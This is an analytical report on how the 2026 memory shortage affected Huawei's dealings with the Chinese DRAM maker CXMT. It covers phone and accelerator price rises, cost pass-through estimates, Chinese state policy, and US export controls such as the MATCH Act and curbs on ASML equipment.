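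Huawei might have some influence over CXMT through chipmaking equipment. US export controls give CXMT a reason to buy Chinese tools, and SiCarrier, a Chinese toolmaker, has close ties to Huawei. A factory depends on its equipment suppliers for spare parts and maintenance, so a supplier can disrupt production long after the sale.

Huawei's leverage over CXMT through SiCarrier is limited. SiCarrier competes with Naura, a larger Chinese equipment maker, and would lose business and reputation if it let a customer down on Huawei's behalf. CXMT also evicted SiCarrier's engineers, which would have been reckless if it had depended heavily on them.

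The extra equipment needed for HBM probably gives SiCarrier little more of an opening, because Chinese companies can still buy most of it abroad. According to Epoch AI, US controls let them import most of the tools for thinning, aligning and bonding wafers, and the Japanese company Tokyo Electron can still sell them machines for etching the deep holes. The main exception is the equipment that fills those holes with copper. Huawei would have more bargaining power with CXMT if CXMT lost access to more foreign tools and SiCarrier made the best replacements.

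## How Huawei raised its own prices

Huawei raised the prices of its main phones by up to 17% on 1 September 2026, and by then it was also charging much more for its Ascend accelerators. Both increases fit the claim that Huawei was paying far more for memory, but they are poor evidence of what CXMT charged, because companies with other suppliers also raised prices.

### Richard Yu's figure of $200 a phone

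Richard Yu, who runs Huawei's consumer business, said on 5 August that "all phones may have to see large-scale price rises" because companies would otherwise be selling them at a loss, according to China Daily's *Phone prices jump amid AI chip supply squeeze* (2026). Yu spoke twelve days after Reuters reported the dispute with CXMT, but he was talking about the whole industry and blamed memory prices in general.

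On 29 September Yu told foreign journalists how much extra Huawei was paying for memory. Huawei's minutes of the meeting, which 凤凰网 reported, put the extra cost at more than $200 a phone, while AsiaOne's *Huawei unveils Mate 90 phones, leans on homegrown chip design* (2026) gives an average of $200. Yu had a reason to stress the cost, since Huawei was about to launch more expensive phones.

His figure allows a rough check on whether Huawei was paying more than the market price. At Counterpoint's third-quarter average of $15.20 per gigabyte, the DRAM in a phone with 12 gigabytes cost about $182. If DRAM prices had risen 3.6-fold since the end of 2025, as TrendForce's surveys suggest, the same memory cost about $51 then, so the increase added roughly $130 to the cost of such a phone.

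Phones also contain flash memory, which CXMT doesn't make. In *Memory Price Surge Triggers Shifts in Smartphone BOM Structure*, Counterpoint Research forecast that DRAM would make up 20% of a mid-range phone's component cost in the second quarter, and flash 16%. If DRAM and flash added to the cost in that ratio, flash contributed another $105, for a total of about $235.

Ordinary market prices could therefore account for all of Yu's $200. 潘 (2026), in *国产手机集体涨价最高涨了1000元*, quotes a blogger's estimate that 12 gigabytes of DRAM and 256 of flash rose from 500 to 2,200 yuan in a year, an increase of about $250. A blogger is a weak source, but the result is similar. This comparison would not detect a modest surcharge, though. If CXMT charged Huawei 15% above the market price, it would add only $27 to a phone with 12 gigabytes, and Huawei has not disclosed how much memory its average phone contains.

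### Phone prices

Oppo was the first Chinese phone maker to raise prices in 2026, on 10 March, and Vivo, Honor and OnePlus followed, according to 潘's *告别低价！手机行业进入涨价周期* (2026). By late July, OnePlus had raised the price of every version of its OnePlus 15 by 1,100 yuan, and Vivo's iQOO brand had raised the price of the iQOO 15 by 400 to 1,000 yuan in a single round, according to 羊城晚报's *存储芯片价格飙涨，多款高端手机涨价超1000元* (2026).

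Huawei moved later, raising the price of its mid-range nova 15 series by 300 yuan on 16 July, according to Yicai, eight days before the Reuters article. The Mate 80 Pro Max, a flagship, was still at its November 2025 launch price at the end of August. Huawei, Honor and Xiaomi then all raised prices on 1 September. The table gives the price in yuan of the cheapest version of each phone, from ITHome's *华为、小米、荣耀手机今日集体调价* (2026).

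| Phone | Before | After | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei Mate 80 | 4,699 | 5,499 | 17% |
| Huawei Mate 80 Pro | 5,999 | 6,999 | 17% |
| Huawei Mate 80 Pro Max | 7,999 | 8,999 | 13% |
| Huawei Enjoy 90 Pro Max | 1,699 | 1,899 | 12% |
| Honor Power2 | 2,699 | 3,199 | 19% |
| Honor Magic8 | 4,499 | 4,799 | 7% |
| Xiaomi 17 | 4,799 | 5,099 | 6% |
| Xiaomi 17 Pro Max | 6,499 | 6,999 | 8% |
| Redmi K90 Max (a Xiaomi brand) | 3,499 | 3,899 | 11% |

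The largest increase that day was 20%, on the higher-storage Honor Power2. Beijing Business Today's *手机“涨声一片”* (2026) called Huawei's increases the most aggressive of the three companies'. But Xiaomi had already raised prices on 2 August. Over the two rounds, the Xiaomi 17 went up by 600 yuan, or 13%, and the Redmi K90 Ultra by 700 yuan, or 23%, according to 潘. The top version of the OnePlus 15 had gone up by 20%. Huawei's 17% increase is well within this range.

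Yu told reporters that Huawei was raising prices "at a slower pace", which is fair, since it waited longer and then raised them by more at once. It may have waited because it had more low-priced memory in stock. Li Jie, the head of OnePlus in China, said in March that differences in timing between brands were mostly due to inventory, according to the financial news service 财联社. WinFuture reported that CXMT withdrew a discount from Huawei, which, if true, could also explain the delay.

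Huawei may also have been trying to win customers from rivals that had already raised their prices. AsiaOne cites IDC data showing that Huawei's phone shipments in China rose 13% between January and August while the market shrank by 7%. Huawei's average selling price fell 14.7% in the second quarter, to $628, while the market's average rose 11.3%, to $543. Its average may have fallen partly because it sold more of its cheaper models. Higher sales would have increased Huawei's need for memory during the months when it was asking CXMT for relief.

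Not all buyers paid the new prices immediately. A Huawei dealer in Guangdong told Yicai that the cheapest Mate 80 still sold for 5,199 yuan in smaller cities, and some online shops had not raised their prices.

On 1 October Huawei launched the Mate 90, starting at 5,999 yuan. The version prices listed in 快科技's *Mate 90系列起售价5999元* (2026) suggest that flash concerned Huawei at least as much as DRAM did. Upgrading from 256 to 512 gigabytes of flash cost 500 yuan on the Mate 80 Pro and 1,000 yuan on the Mate 90 Pro. Upgrading from 12 to 16 gigabytes of DRAM cost 500 yuan on both. Marketing and cost both affect these price differences, but a company struggling with an exceptional DRAM price might be expected to charge more for extra DRAM.

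### How memory costs reach the price of a phone

If memory makes up a share *s* of a phone's component cost and its price is multiplied by *k*, the total component cost rises by *s*(*k* − 1). IDC had earlier estimated *s* at 15% to 20% for a mid-range phone. By late August, IDC (2026) found that memory costs had risen by more than 300% in a year, so *k* was more than 4.

With *s* = 15% and *k* = 4, the component cost rises by 45%, and memory makes up 41% of the new total. Counterpoint estimated similar figures for the second quarter, with the component cost of a mid-range phone up 52% in a year and memory making up 40% of it, according to 金融界's *Counterpoint：智能手机内存价格第二季度环比增长超80%* (2026).

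Suppose a phone sells to shops for $500 and contains $300 of components, of which $45 is memory. If the cost of memory quadruples to $180, the components cost $435. The maker has to decide how much of the extra $135 to pass on.

| Maker's choice | New price | Increase | Left after paying for components |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the old price | $500 | 0% | $65 |
| Pass on part of the cost | $575 | 15% | $140 |
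| Pass on the whole cost | $635 | 27% | $200 |
| Keep the same percentage margin | $725 | 45% | $290 |

The maker in the second row raises its price by $75, passing on 56% of the extra cost. Huawei's increase of 800 yuan (about $119) on the Mate 80 looks similar, at 60% of Yu's $200. On the Mate 80 Pro, Huawei added 1,000 yuan, about 75% of Yu's figure.

Huawei probably recovered less than these percentages suggest, because shops and the tax authorities take part of the retail price and because its flagships contain more memory than its average phone. That supports Yu's statement that Huawei was bearing some of the cost. By comparison, Counterpoint Research's *Accessible flagship smartphones might be the best value for consumers in 2026* estimated that an extra $150 of components in an $800 phone could raise its retail price by more than $200.

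Huawei's price increases are in one respect a better guide to memory costs than its rivals' increases. Qualcomm, which supplies processors to many phone makers, raised its prices on 1 September, and China Daily names this as a major reason for the phone price increases that day. Huawei's Mate phones use its own Kirin processors, so Qualcomm's prices do not explain why the Mate phones became more expensive.

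### Accelerator prices

Reuters' *China’s AI chipmakers raise prices as high-bandwidth memory shortage bites* (10 September 2026) reported new prices for three Ascend accelerators. Each price came from two or three unnamed people, and Huawei did not comment. The percentages for the 950PR and the 910C, and the earlier price of the 950DT, are calculated from Reuters' figures.

| Accelerator | Earlier price, in yuan | Price in September, in yuan | Increase |
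|---|---|---|---|
| 950DT | 167,000–208,000, in July | Above 250,000 | 20–50% |
| 950PR | About 60,000, in January | Above 80,000 | At least 33% |
| 910C | About 90,000, in January | Above 110,000 | At least 22% |

The 950DT prices are quotes for a product that Huawei had not yet released, and the increase depended on the terms of each contract.

Huawei's competitors also raised prices. Cambricon raised the price of its next accelerator, the 690, by 20% to 30% in the same two months, and the smaller companies MetaX and Iluvatar CoreX made similar increases. According to 观察者网, Cambricon told a Chinese newspaper that it had not published any news of a price rise, which does not rule one out.

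Reuters's sources attributed Huawei's price increases to the rising cost of HBM, especially its high price on the grey market. This is plausible, since memory is a large part of an accelerator's cost and four competing companies raised their prices at about the same time. The article does not claim that CXMT caused the increases, and it does not mention the company.

The three accelerators probably use different kinds of memory, so CXMT's possible influence differs between them. It is weakest for the 910C, which probably uses mostly stockpiled foreign HBM. Huawei would have bought that memory long before the dispute with CXMT, yet it still raised the 910C's price by 20,000 yuan. It may have been passing on the cost of replacing the stock, or charging what customers would pay.

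CXMT is more likely to have supplied the memory in the 950PR. At the market's average price, its 112 gigabytes would have cost about $470 at the end of 2025 and $1,700 in the third quarter of 2026. The difference is about 8,200 yuan, or 41% of the 20,000-yuan increase. So even if CXMT supplied all of this memory and charged the market price, most of the increase would have come from something else.

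The 950DT's price rose by 42,000 to 83,000 yuan in two months. If memory caused the entire increase, the accelerator's 144 gigabytes of HBM became $43 to $86 more expensive per gigabyte. The full price of ordinary DRAM was only $15.20 per gigabyte, and CXMT's average price rose by at most 19% that quarter. HBM prices could conceivably have risen that much on the grey market, but CXMT had hardly any HBM to sell.

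Huawei could also charge more because it couldn't make enough accelerators. Eric Xu, its rotating chairman, said in September that production limits kept the company from meeting Chinese demand for the Ascend 950, according to AsiaOne. Yu said that Ascend and Huawei's phone processors were competing for the same scarce capacity at China's advanced chip factories. US export controls also limited supplies from Nvidia, so Huawei could have charged its customers more even if memory had stayed cheap.

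### The cost of AI computing in China

Huawei shipped 572,000 AI accelerators in the first half of 2026, up from just over 300,000 a year earlier, according to IDC figures in 凤凰网's *英伟达中国数据中心AI芯片市场份额降至34%* (2026). That was 28% of the Chinese market for data-centre accelerators, behind Nvidia's 34%. Alibaba's T-Head had 7% and Cambricon 5%.

If Huawei sold another 572,000 units of the 950PR in the second half at 20,000 yuan more than the January price, its customers would pay an extra 11.4 billion yuan, or about $1.7 billion. A billion yuan bought about 16,700 units at 60,000 yuan each but buys only 12,500 at 80,000, so a company with a fixed budget would get a quarter less computing power. The cost of a whole data centre rises by a smaller percentage, because the owner also pays for buildings, electricity and networking.

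Customers can't easily avoid the increase by switching to another Chinese supplier, because the others have raised prices too. ByteDance, whose largest Chinese supplier of accelerators is Huawei, has been adding suppliers instead. According to Reuters, Iluvatar CoreX doubled the number of accelerators it plans to ship to ByteDance in 2026 to 100,000, partly by giving up some it had meant to use itself.

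Zhang reports that TrendForce expects Chinese shipments of high-end AI chips to rise 83% in 2026, to 5 million. If prices had risen only because of higher costs, buyers would normally have bought less, so the expected growth suggests that strong demand accounts for a good part of the price increases.

### Separating CXMT's part from the rest

The increase in a phone's price can be written as

*increase* = *p* × (*M* + *X* + *O*)

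where *M* is the rise in memory costs at market prices, *X* is anything extra that CXMT charged Huawei, *O* is the rise in other costs, and *p* is the share of the total that Huawei passed on. For the Mate 80, the increase was 800 yuan. Suppose that *M* was 1,000 yuan and *O* was zero. If Huawei passed on 80% of its costs, *X* was zero. If it passed on 60%, *X* was about 330 yuan. The same retail price is compatible with CXMT charging Huawei the market price or considerably more, and Huawei has not published *p*.

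Comparing Huawei with its rivals doesn't solve the problem, because Xiaomi, Oppo, Vivo and Honor also buy from CXMT, and an across-the-board increase would raise their costs too. The companies' phones also contain different amounts of memory, and each company had its own inventory and its own reasons to protect profit or market share.

Huawei's rivals would have faced higher prices even without CXMT. ITHome reported that Samsung raised its quotes by 90% to 95% in the first quarter, 58% to 63% in the second and about 20% in the third. The first two ranges are so close to TrendForce's market figures that they may be market averages rather than Samsung's own quotes. Oppo and Vivo reportedly rejected the third increase, which they could do because they also bought from SK Hynix, Micron and CXMT. Huawei had fewer other sellers, so it was less able to reject an increase from CXMT, even if its phone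 prices rose no faster than its rivals'.

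## How governments and new factories could shift the balance

Huawei could pay less for memory if the Chinese government pressed CXMT to lower its prices, or if new factories ended the shortage. Neither had visibly happened by early December 2026. The US Congress was close to passing restrictions on chipmaking equipment that could slow CXMT's expansion and keep Huawei's memory costs high for longer.

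### Complaints to the industry ministry

Several Chinese electronics and technology companies complained to China's industry ministry in 2026 about price increases by CXMT and YMTC, according to two people cited by Reuters. The companies said the increases had delayed their product launches. The two people would not name the companies, so we can't tell whether Huawei was one of them, but the complaints suggest that the problem went beyond Huawei.

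In April the ministry said it would crack down on hoarding memory chips to drive up prices. Reuters does not link this warning to the complaints. Traders and distributors can hoard more easily than CXMT, whose plants in Hefei and Beijing were running at full capacity, according to a source quoted in Tom's Hardware's *China's CXMT and YMTC to memory output*, so the warning probably had little direct effect on CXMT's prices. It could still have helped Huawei slightly, because if traders sold off their stocks, brokers would have to charge less, and Huawei could cite the lower price in its talks with CXMT.

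There is no public sign that the ministry then set a price or told CXMT to lower its prices. It may have intervened privately, but CXMT's gross margin rose again in the third quarter, so any intervention had little effect on its overall prices. A price concession to one or two customers would be harder to detect from the margin.

China has pressured memory makers before, but they were foreign. In May 2018, after a long rise in DRAM prices and complaints from Chinese phone makers, the country's antitrust regulator opened an investigation of Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron. It never announced a penalty, and prices began to fall that autumn because supply had caught up with demand.

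An investigation of CXMT would be more awkward because the city of Hefei paid for most of its early growth and the Big Fund, China's state-backed chip investment fund, also supports it. Lower memory prices would help Huawei and other phone makers, but they would leave CXMT, which officials regard as strategic infrastructure, with less of the money it needs for new plants. If Beijing wants to help Huawei, it is more likely to make a private request to CXMT than to bring a public case.

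### How Beijing supports demand for CXMT's memory

Chinese authorities have asked CXMT and YMTC to serve domestic companies first, three people told Reuters. This puts Huawei ahead of foreign buyers such as Apple, but not ahead of Xiaomi or Tencent. CXMT hopes to enter the US market eventually, but it loses little by complying during the shortage because Chinese customers already want more memory than it can make. The request would hurt CXMT more in a glut, when it would need foreign customers to keep its factories busy.

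Two people also told Reuters that Chinese state-owned companies face restrictions on buying foreign memory. These restrictions don't apply directly to Huawei, which is not state-owned, but they give CXMT other customers who can't easily turn to Samsung. In the invented shortage example, the seller's floor was $1,200 and a buyer shut out by other makers paid $1,450. If a state-owned company would pay $1,300 for that module, the seller's floor rises to $1,300 and the even split becomes $1,500, so Huawei would pay more even though its own alternatives had not changed.

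The restrictions might also affect Huawei through its customers. If a state-owned company required Chinese memory in the servers it bought from Huawei, Huawei could not fill that order with Samsung modules from a broker. No source reports such a requirement.

Beijing's 2023 restrictions on Micron's products leave some Chinese buyers with one fewer supplier. Tom's Hardware writes that Micron effectively lost access to the Chinese market as a result, but that seems too strong, since Lenovo reportedly has a long-term agreement with Micron.

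All this support gives officials influence over CXMT's prices. For instance, CXMT is discussing another plant with local authorities, who could ask for cheaper memory for local companies in return for land or money. So far, the known policies have mostly guaranteed CXMT's sales without visibly limiting its prices.

### The Pentagon's list and the Entity List

In January 2025, the US Defense Department put CXMT on its Section 1260H list of companies it considers linked to the Chinese military. It kept CXMT there after a review in June 2026, according to Evertiq's *CXMT sues Pentagon over ‘Chinese military company’ designation* (2026). The listing can damage a company's reputation and its chances of winning defence business, but it doesn't by itself stop Apple from buying CXMT's chips or American companies from selling equipment to CXMT.

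CXMT sued the Pentagon in a federal court in Washington on 28 August. It argues that its chips follow ordinary civilian standards, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's top DRAM maker CXMT sues Pentagon over its blacklisting*. Mark Shi, a compliance lawyer in Shanghai, said in *CXMT joins growing list of Chinese tech firms suing US Pentagon* (2026) that the case would test whether broad ties to the industry ministry or the state-asset regulator were enough to label a company as linked to the military. The article also describes recent rulings in which US judges examined the government's evidence against other Chinese companies.

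The lawsuit gives CXMT a reason to avoid any public arrangement with the ministry over prices. If the ministry openly told CXMT what to charge Huawei, the Pentagon could use that as evidence of close ties. Any price guidance is therefore likely to stay private.

The Entity List is a more serious threat, because a listing would restrict CXMT's access to American equipment, parts and software. A US interagency committee approved CXMT for the list in 2025, but the Commerce Department has not added it. Shepardson (2026) reports in *Trump’s Commerce chief Lutnick criticized over chip exports after Nvidia CEO resignation* that by 12 November 2026 the department had posted no additions since October 2025, the longest gap in more than a decade. Listings were also pending for more than 100 other companies that officials had flagged as security risks. The Wire China reports that the administration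 had paused several actions against China to preserve a trade truce, so the delay in listing CXMT may have little to do with the company.

Apple has told the administration that it needs Chinese memory and has asked for assurances that CXMT will stay off the list, according to two people cited by Reuters. Micron has urged Congress to restrict CXMT and YMTC, including their access to equipment. Each company is arguing for its own commercial interest. Apple wants another supplier, and Micron has warned its investors about growing competition from the two Chinese makers.

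Many members of Congress are closer to Micron's position. On 30 July a group of senators led by Jim Banks, a Republican, and Chuck Schumer, a Democrat, wrote to Tim Cook urging Apple to give up any plan to buy from CXMT or YMTC, according to *CXMT’s blockbuster IPO will test whether China’s memory makers are ready* (Ang, 2026). The senators argued that Apple would become dependent on a company the US government had labelled a military company. On 12 November Tom Cotton, the Republican chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, urged the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, to bar CXMT from the US market and deny it American technology, Shepardson reports.

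Keeping Apple away from CXMT would, if anything, help Huawei, because a very large buyer would not be bidding for the same chips. Cutting CXMT off from American equipment would hurt Huawei by reducing the number of chips CXMT can make. If CXMT has been keeping Huawei's partners at a distance to avoid US sanctions, it would have less reason to do so once Washington had put it on the Entity List.

### Why CXMT needs ASML's machines

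Equipment from the Dutch company ASML matters even more to CXMT. ASML makes most of the world's advanced lithography machines, which use light to print circuit patterns on wafers. The narrowest line that a machine can print in one exposure is roughly

*R* = *k* × *λ* / *NA*

Here *λ* is the wavelength of the light and *NA*, the numerical aperture, describes how wide a cone of light the lens can focus. The factor *k* depends on the manufacturing process, and engineers can get it down to about 0.27. CXMT uses deep-ultraviolet (DUV) machines. The best of these are immersion machines, which hold a thin film of water between the lens and the wafer. They use light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres and have a numerical aperture of 1.35, so the narrowest line they can print is about 39 nanometres wide.

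Modern DRAM has finer lines than deep-ultraviolet (DUV) light can print in one step. A manufacturer using DUV prints a wider pattern, then uses extra layers of material and etching to turn each line into two or four. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron can print some layers in one step with extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which use light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres and can print lines about 13 nanometres wide. The Dutch government has withheld export licences for EUV machines to China since 2019.

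The extra steps take time and create more chances for defects. Rolf Bulk, an analyst at the research firm Futurum quoted by Ang, estimated that CXMT spends 20% to 30% more than its larger rivals for each bit of memory. CXMT can easily afford the extra cost while prices are high, but it could not make DRAM at close to its present scale without DUV machines.

China has few alternatives to ASML. Ray Wang, an analyst at SemiAnalysis, told Reuters that China is further behind in lithography than in any other chipmaking equipment, and that more restrictions on it would be the biggest challenge for Chinese memory makers. A Chinese company has reportedly begun to manufacture an immersion DUV machine, but the machine would have to print billions of tiny features consistently and with few defects before CXMT could rely on it.

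YMTC would cope better than CXMT. Since the US added it to the Entity List in 2022, YMTC has replaced around half of its equipment with Chinese machines, according to two people cited by Reuters. It has also developed ways to stack more layers of flash memory with less advanced tools. CXMT can't easily copy the stacking approach, because conventional DRAM gains capacity mainly from smaller features.

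### The MATCH Act

The Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act is a US bill that would restrict selling chipmaking equipment to China and servicing machines already there. It would give allies such as the Netherlands and Japan 150 days to adopt matching controls. If they refused, the United States could apply its own controls to their companies' equipment, according to 快科技's *美拟收紧对华芯片设备出口 荷兰国会力挺ASML* (2026).

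The bill was not yet law on 5 December 2026, but it seemed likely to pass. Congressional leaders planned to attach it to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Senator Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose approval the leaders needed, agreed on 3 December. The leaders hoped for a final vote before the holiday recess, according to *美國會推 MATCH Act 擴大晶片設備禁令 歐盟艾司摩爾首當其衝* (葉, 2026).

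The Netherlands strongly objects to the US bill to curb ASML's sales. Its trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament that ASML might be unable to do business in China at all (Quell, 2026, *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales*). China provides about 20% of ASML's revenue, and JPMorgan estimated that the bill could reduce the company's total revenue by 10% (Pascoe, 2026, *JP Morgan analysts say US law will cut ASML revenue by 10%*). ASML argues that the restrictions would speed up China's development of its own machines.

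Limits on new machines would mainly slow CXMT's expansion, but limits on servicing could also reduce its existing output, since lithography machines need spare parts and regular adjustment. An earlier version of the bill would have banned ASML from servicing restricted machines, but negotiators softened it to allow servicing with US government permission. The effect would depend on how often officials gave that permission, and Reuters describes the Trump administration as divided over CXMT.

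If the president signed the bill on 31 December, the 150 days would end on 30 May 2027. CXMT would probably still be installing equipment in its new Shanghai plant then, so it has a good reason to buy as many machines and spare parts as it can before the deadline.

If poor servicing cut CXMT's output by a tenth, world supply would fall by only about 1%, because CXMT has about 9% of the world market. Samsung and other memory makers would benefit slightly, but CXMT would almost certainly earn less. Its price would have to rise by more than 11% to make up for selling 10% fewer chips, and a 1% fall in world supply would probably not raise prices that much.

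Restrictions meant to weaken China's chip industry could make Huawei more dependent on CXMT. If they reduced CXMT's output, Xiaomi and Lenovo could try to buy more from Korea, but Huawei would have to compete for the chips CXMT still made or pay a broker. CXMT would therefore have more power over Huawei in each sale, even though it would have fewer chips to sell.

Something similar may already have happened to Apple. Hsiao reported in August that the limits on CXMT's DUV equipment had strengthened Samsung and SK Hynix in their talks with Apple by making CXMT a less convincing alternative.

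### CXMT's new plants

CXMT is building plants in Shanghai and Hefei, and three people told Reuters it was discussing a third elsewhere. Together they would raise its capacity to more than 600,000 wafers a month. Tom's Hardware, citing Nikkei Asia, reports that the Shanghai plant should start volume production in 2027 and will be two to three times as large as CXMT's existing site in Hefei. One of Reuters' sources said CXMT would overtake Micron in capacity by 2030 if everything went to plan.

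Reuters describes CXMT's target of at least 600,000 wafers a month as more than doubling its capacity, which implies a starting point below 300,000. Wang and colleagues expected CXMT to reach 350,000 by the end of 2026. It would then need to add at least 250,000 more to meet the target.

An extra 250,000 wafers would add about 12% to the combined capacity of the four largest makers. CXMT needs roughly 30% more wafers than its rivals for the same amount of memory, so the addition to supply would be closer to 10%. The Wire China cites an IDC forecast that world DRAM supply would grow by 16% in 2026. CXMT's whole expansion over several years would therefore add less memory than the industry was forecast to add in 2026 alone. The increase would be smaller still if CXMT used part of the Shanghai plant to make HBM, and Nikkei's sources suggest that it plans to install HBM3 production lines there.

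The effect on Chinese buyers would be much greater. Output would rise by about 70%, from 350,000 wafers to 600,000, and Chinese companies get priority in buying it. Huawei would benefit more than most because it has so few other suppliers.

The new plants won't help Huawei soon. Reuters reports that the first could start operating as early as 2027, but a new plant usually begins with a small part of its final capacity and adds machines over several years. CXMT will probably build as fast as it can get equipment. Producing more could lower its own prices, but it would lose customers and market share if it held back while others expanded.

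### How long the shortage could last

Analysts cited by The Wire China expect the shortage to last at least until the end of 2027. Micron told investors in June 2026 that the shortage would continue into 2027 and might not begin to ease until 2028, according to Yicai's *Micron's Strong Results Send Chinese Memory Chip Stocks to Record Highs*. The head of Team Group gave a similar forecast of late 2028 at the earliest.

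Micron and Team Group both sell memory, and customers who expect a long shortage are more willing to sign long agreements at high prices, so the two companies' forecasts warrant some caution. But plants take years to build, and the announced opening dates make an early end to the shortage unlikely unless demand weakens.

The date is hard to predict because it depends on a small difference between two growth rates. Suppose that customers want 105 units of memory at current prices and makers can supply 100. Supply then grows by 16% a year, the rate in IDC's forecast for 2026. If *g* is the yearly growth in demand, the time until supply catches up is

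*t* = ln(1.05) / ln(1.16 / (1 + *g*))

| Yearly growth in demand | Years until the shortage ends |
|---|---|
| 12% | 1.4 |
| 13% | 1.9 |
| 14% | 2.8 |
| 15% | 5.6 |

The 5% gap and the demand growth rates are invented, but the table shows why sensible people can disagree by years about when the shortage will end. If AI companies expand their data centres slightly faster than expected, a shortage that would have ended in early 2028 could continue into the next decade, and if they cut their spending, it could end within months.

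### What happens when supply catches up

Past memory booms have ended badly for sellers. High prices encourage every maker to build at about the same time, and plants take so long to build that no maker knows how much supply the others will add until it arrives. Most of the cost of a DRAM chip is in the plant and its machines, so a maker that can't get a good price is often better off selling cheaply than leaving a plant idle.

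In the 2023 slump, CXMT spent about 2.13 yuan to make each yuan's worth of memory it sold. Its higher cost per bit would again be a disadvantage in the next slump, when Samsung could profit at prices that left CXMT with a loss.

Huawei would benefit from a glut even if it still couldn't buy from Samsung. Xiaomi and Lenovo would have plenty of offers, so CXMT would need Huawei's orders more. Brokers would also charge less. In the invented example of a glut, the seller's floor was $300 and an ordinary buyer paid $325. If a buyer shut out by other makers had to pay a broker $400, splitting the gap between $300 and $400 evenly would give a price of $350. The extra cost of being shut out would fall from $150 to $25.

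This boom may last longer than earlier ones, or at least end more gently. Long-term agreements with a price floor would keep some revenue from falling as fast as the market price, and HBM will keep taking up wafers. US restrictions could also delay the Chinese plants that might otherwise flood the market. Kong Tuan Yuen, a researcher at the National University of Singapore quoted by Ang, expects Chinese chipmakers to keep gaining from AI investment, government pressure to buy domestic memory, and demand from foreign companies such as Apple.

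The long-term agreements offer less protection than they appear to, because customers have a strong reason to renegotiate if the market price falls far below the contract price. Some of the demand also comes from AI spending that companies could cut quickly. Barbora Valockova, a researcher at the Lee Kuan Yew School of Public Policy in Singapore, told Ang that shortages, AI demand and state policy were distorting the market. Tom's Hardware adds that new Chinese capacity could make the next swing larger once demand for AI settles.

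New Samsung or Micron plants would help Huawei only indirectly, by drawing other customers away from CXMT, whereas YMTC could sell to Huawei directly. The Wuhan plant where YMTC plans to make DRAM should open around 2027, and a YMTC supplier told Nikkei Asia that it was "only a matter of time" before the company made good DRAM. If the supplier is right, Huawei could have a second large Chinese supplier before the worldwide shortage ends.
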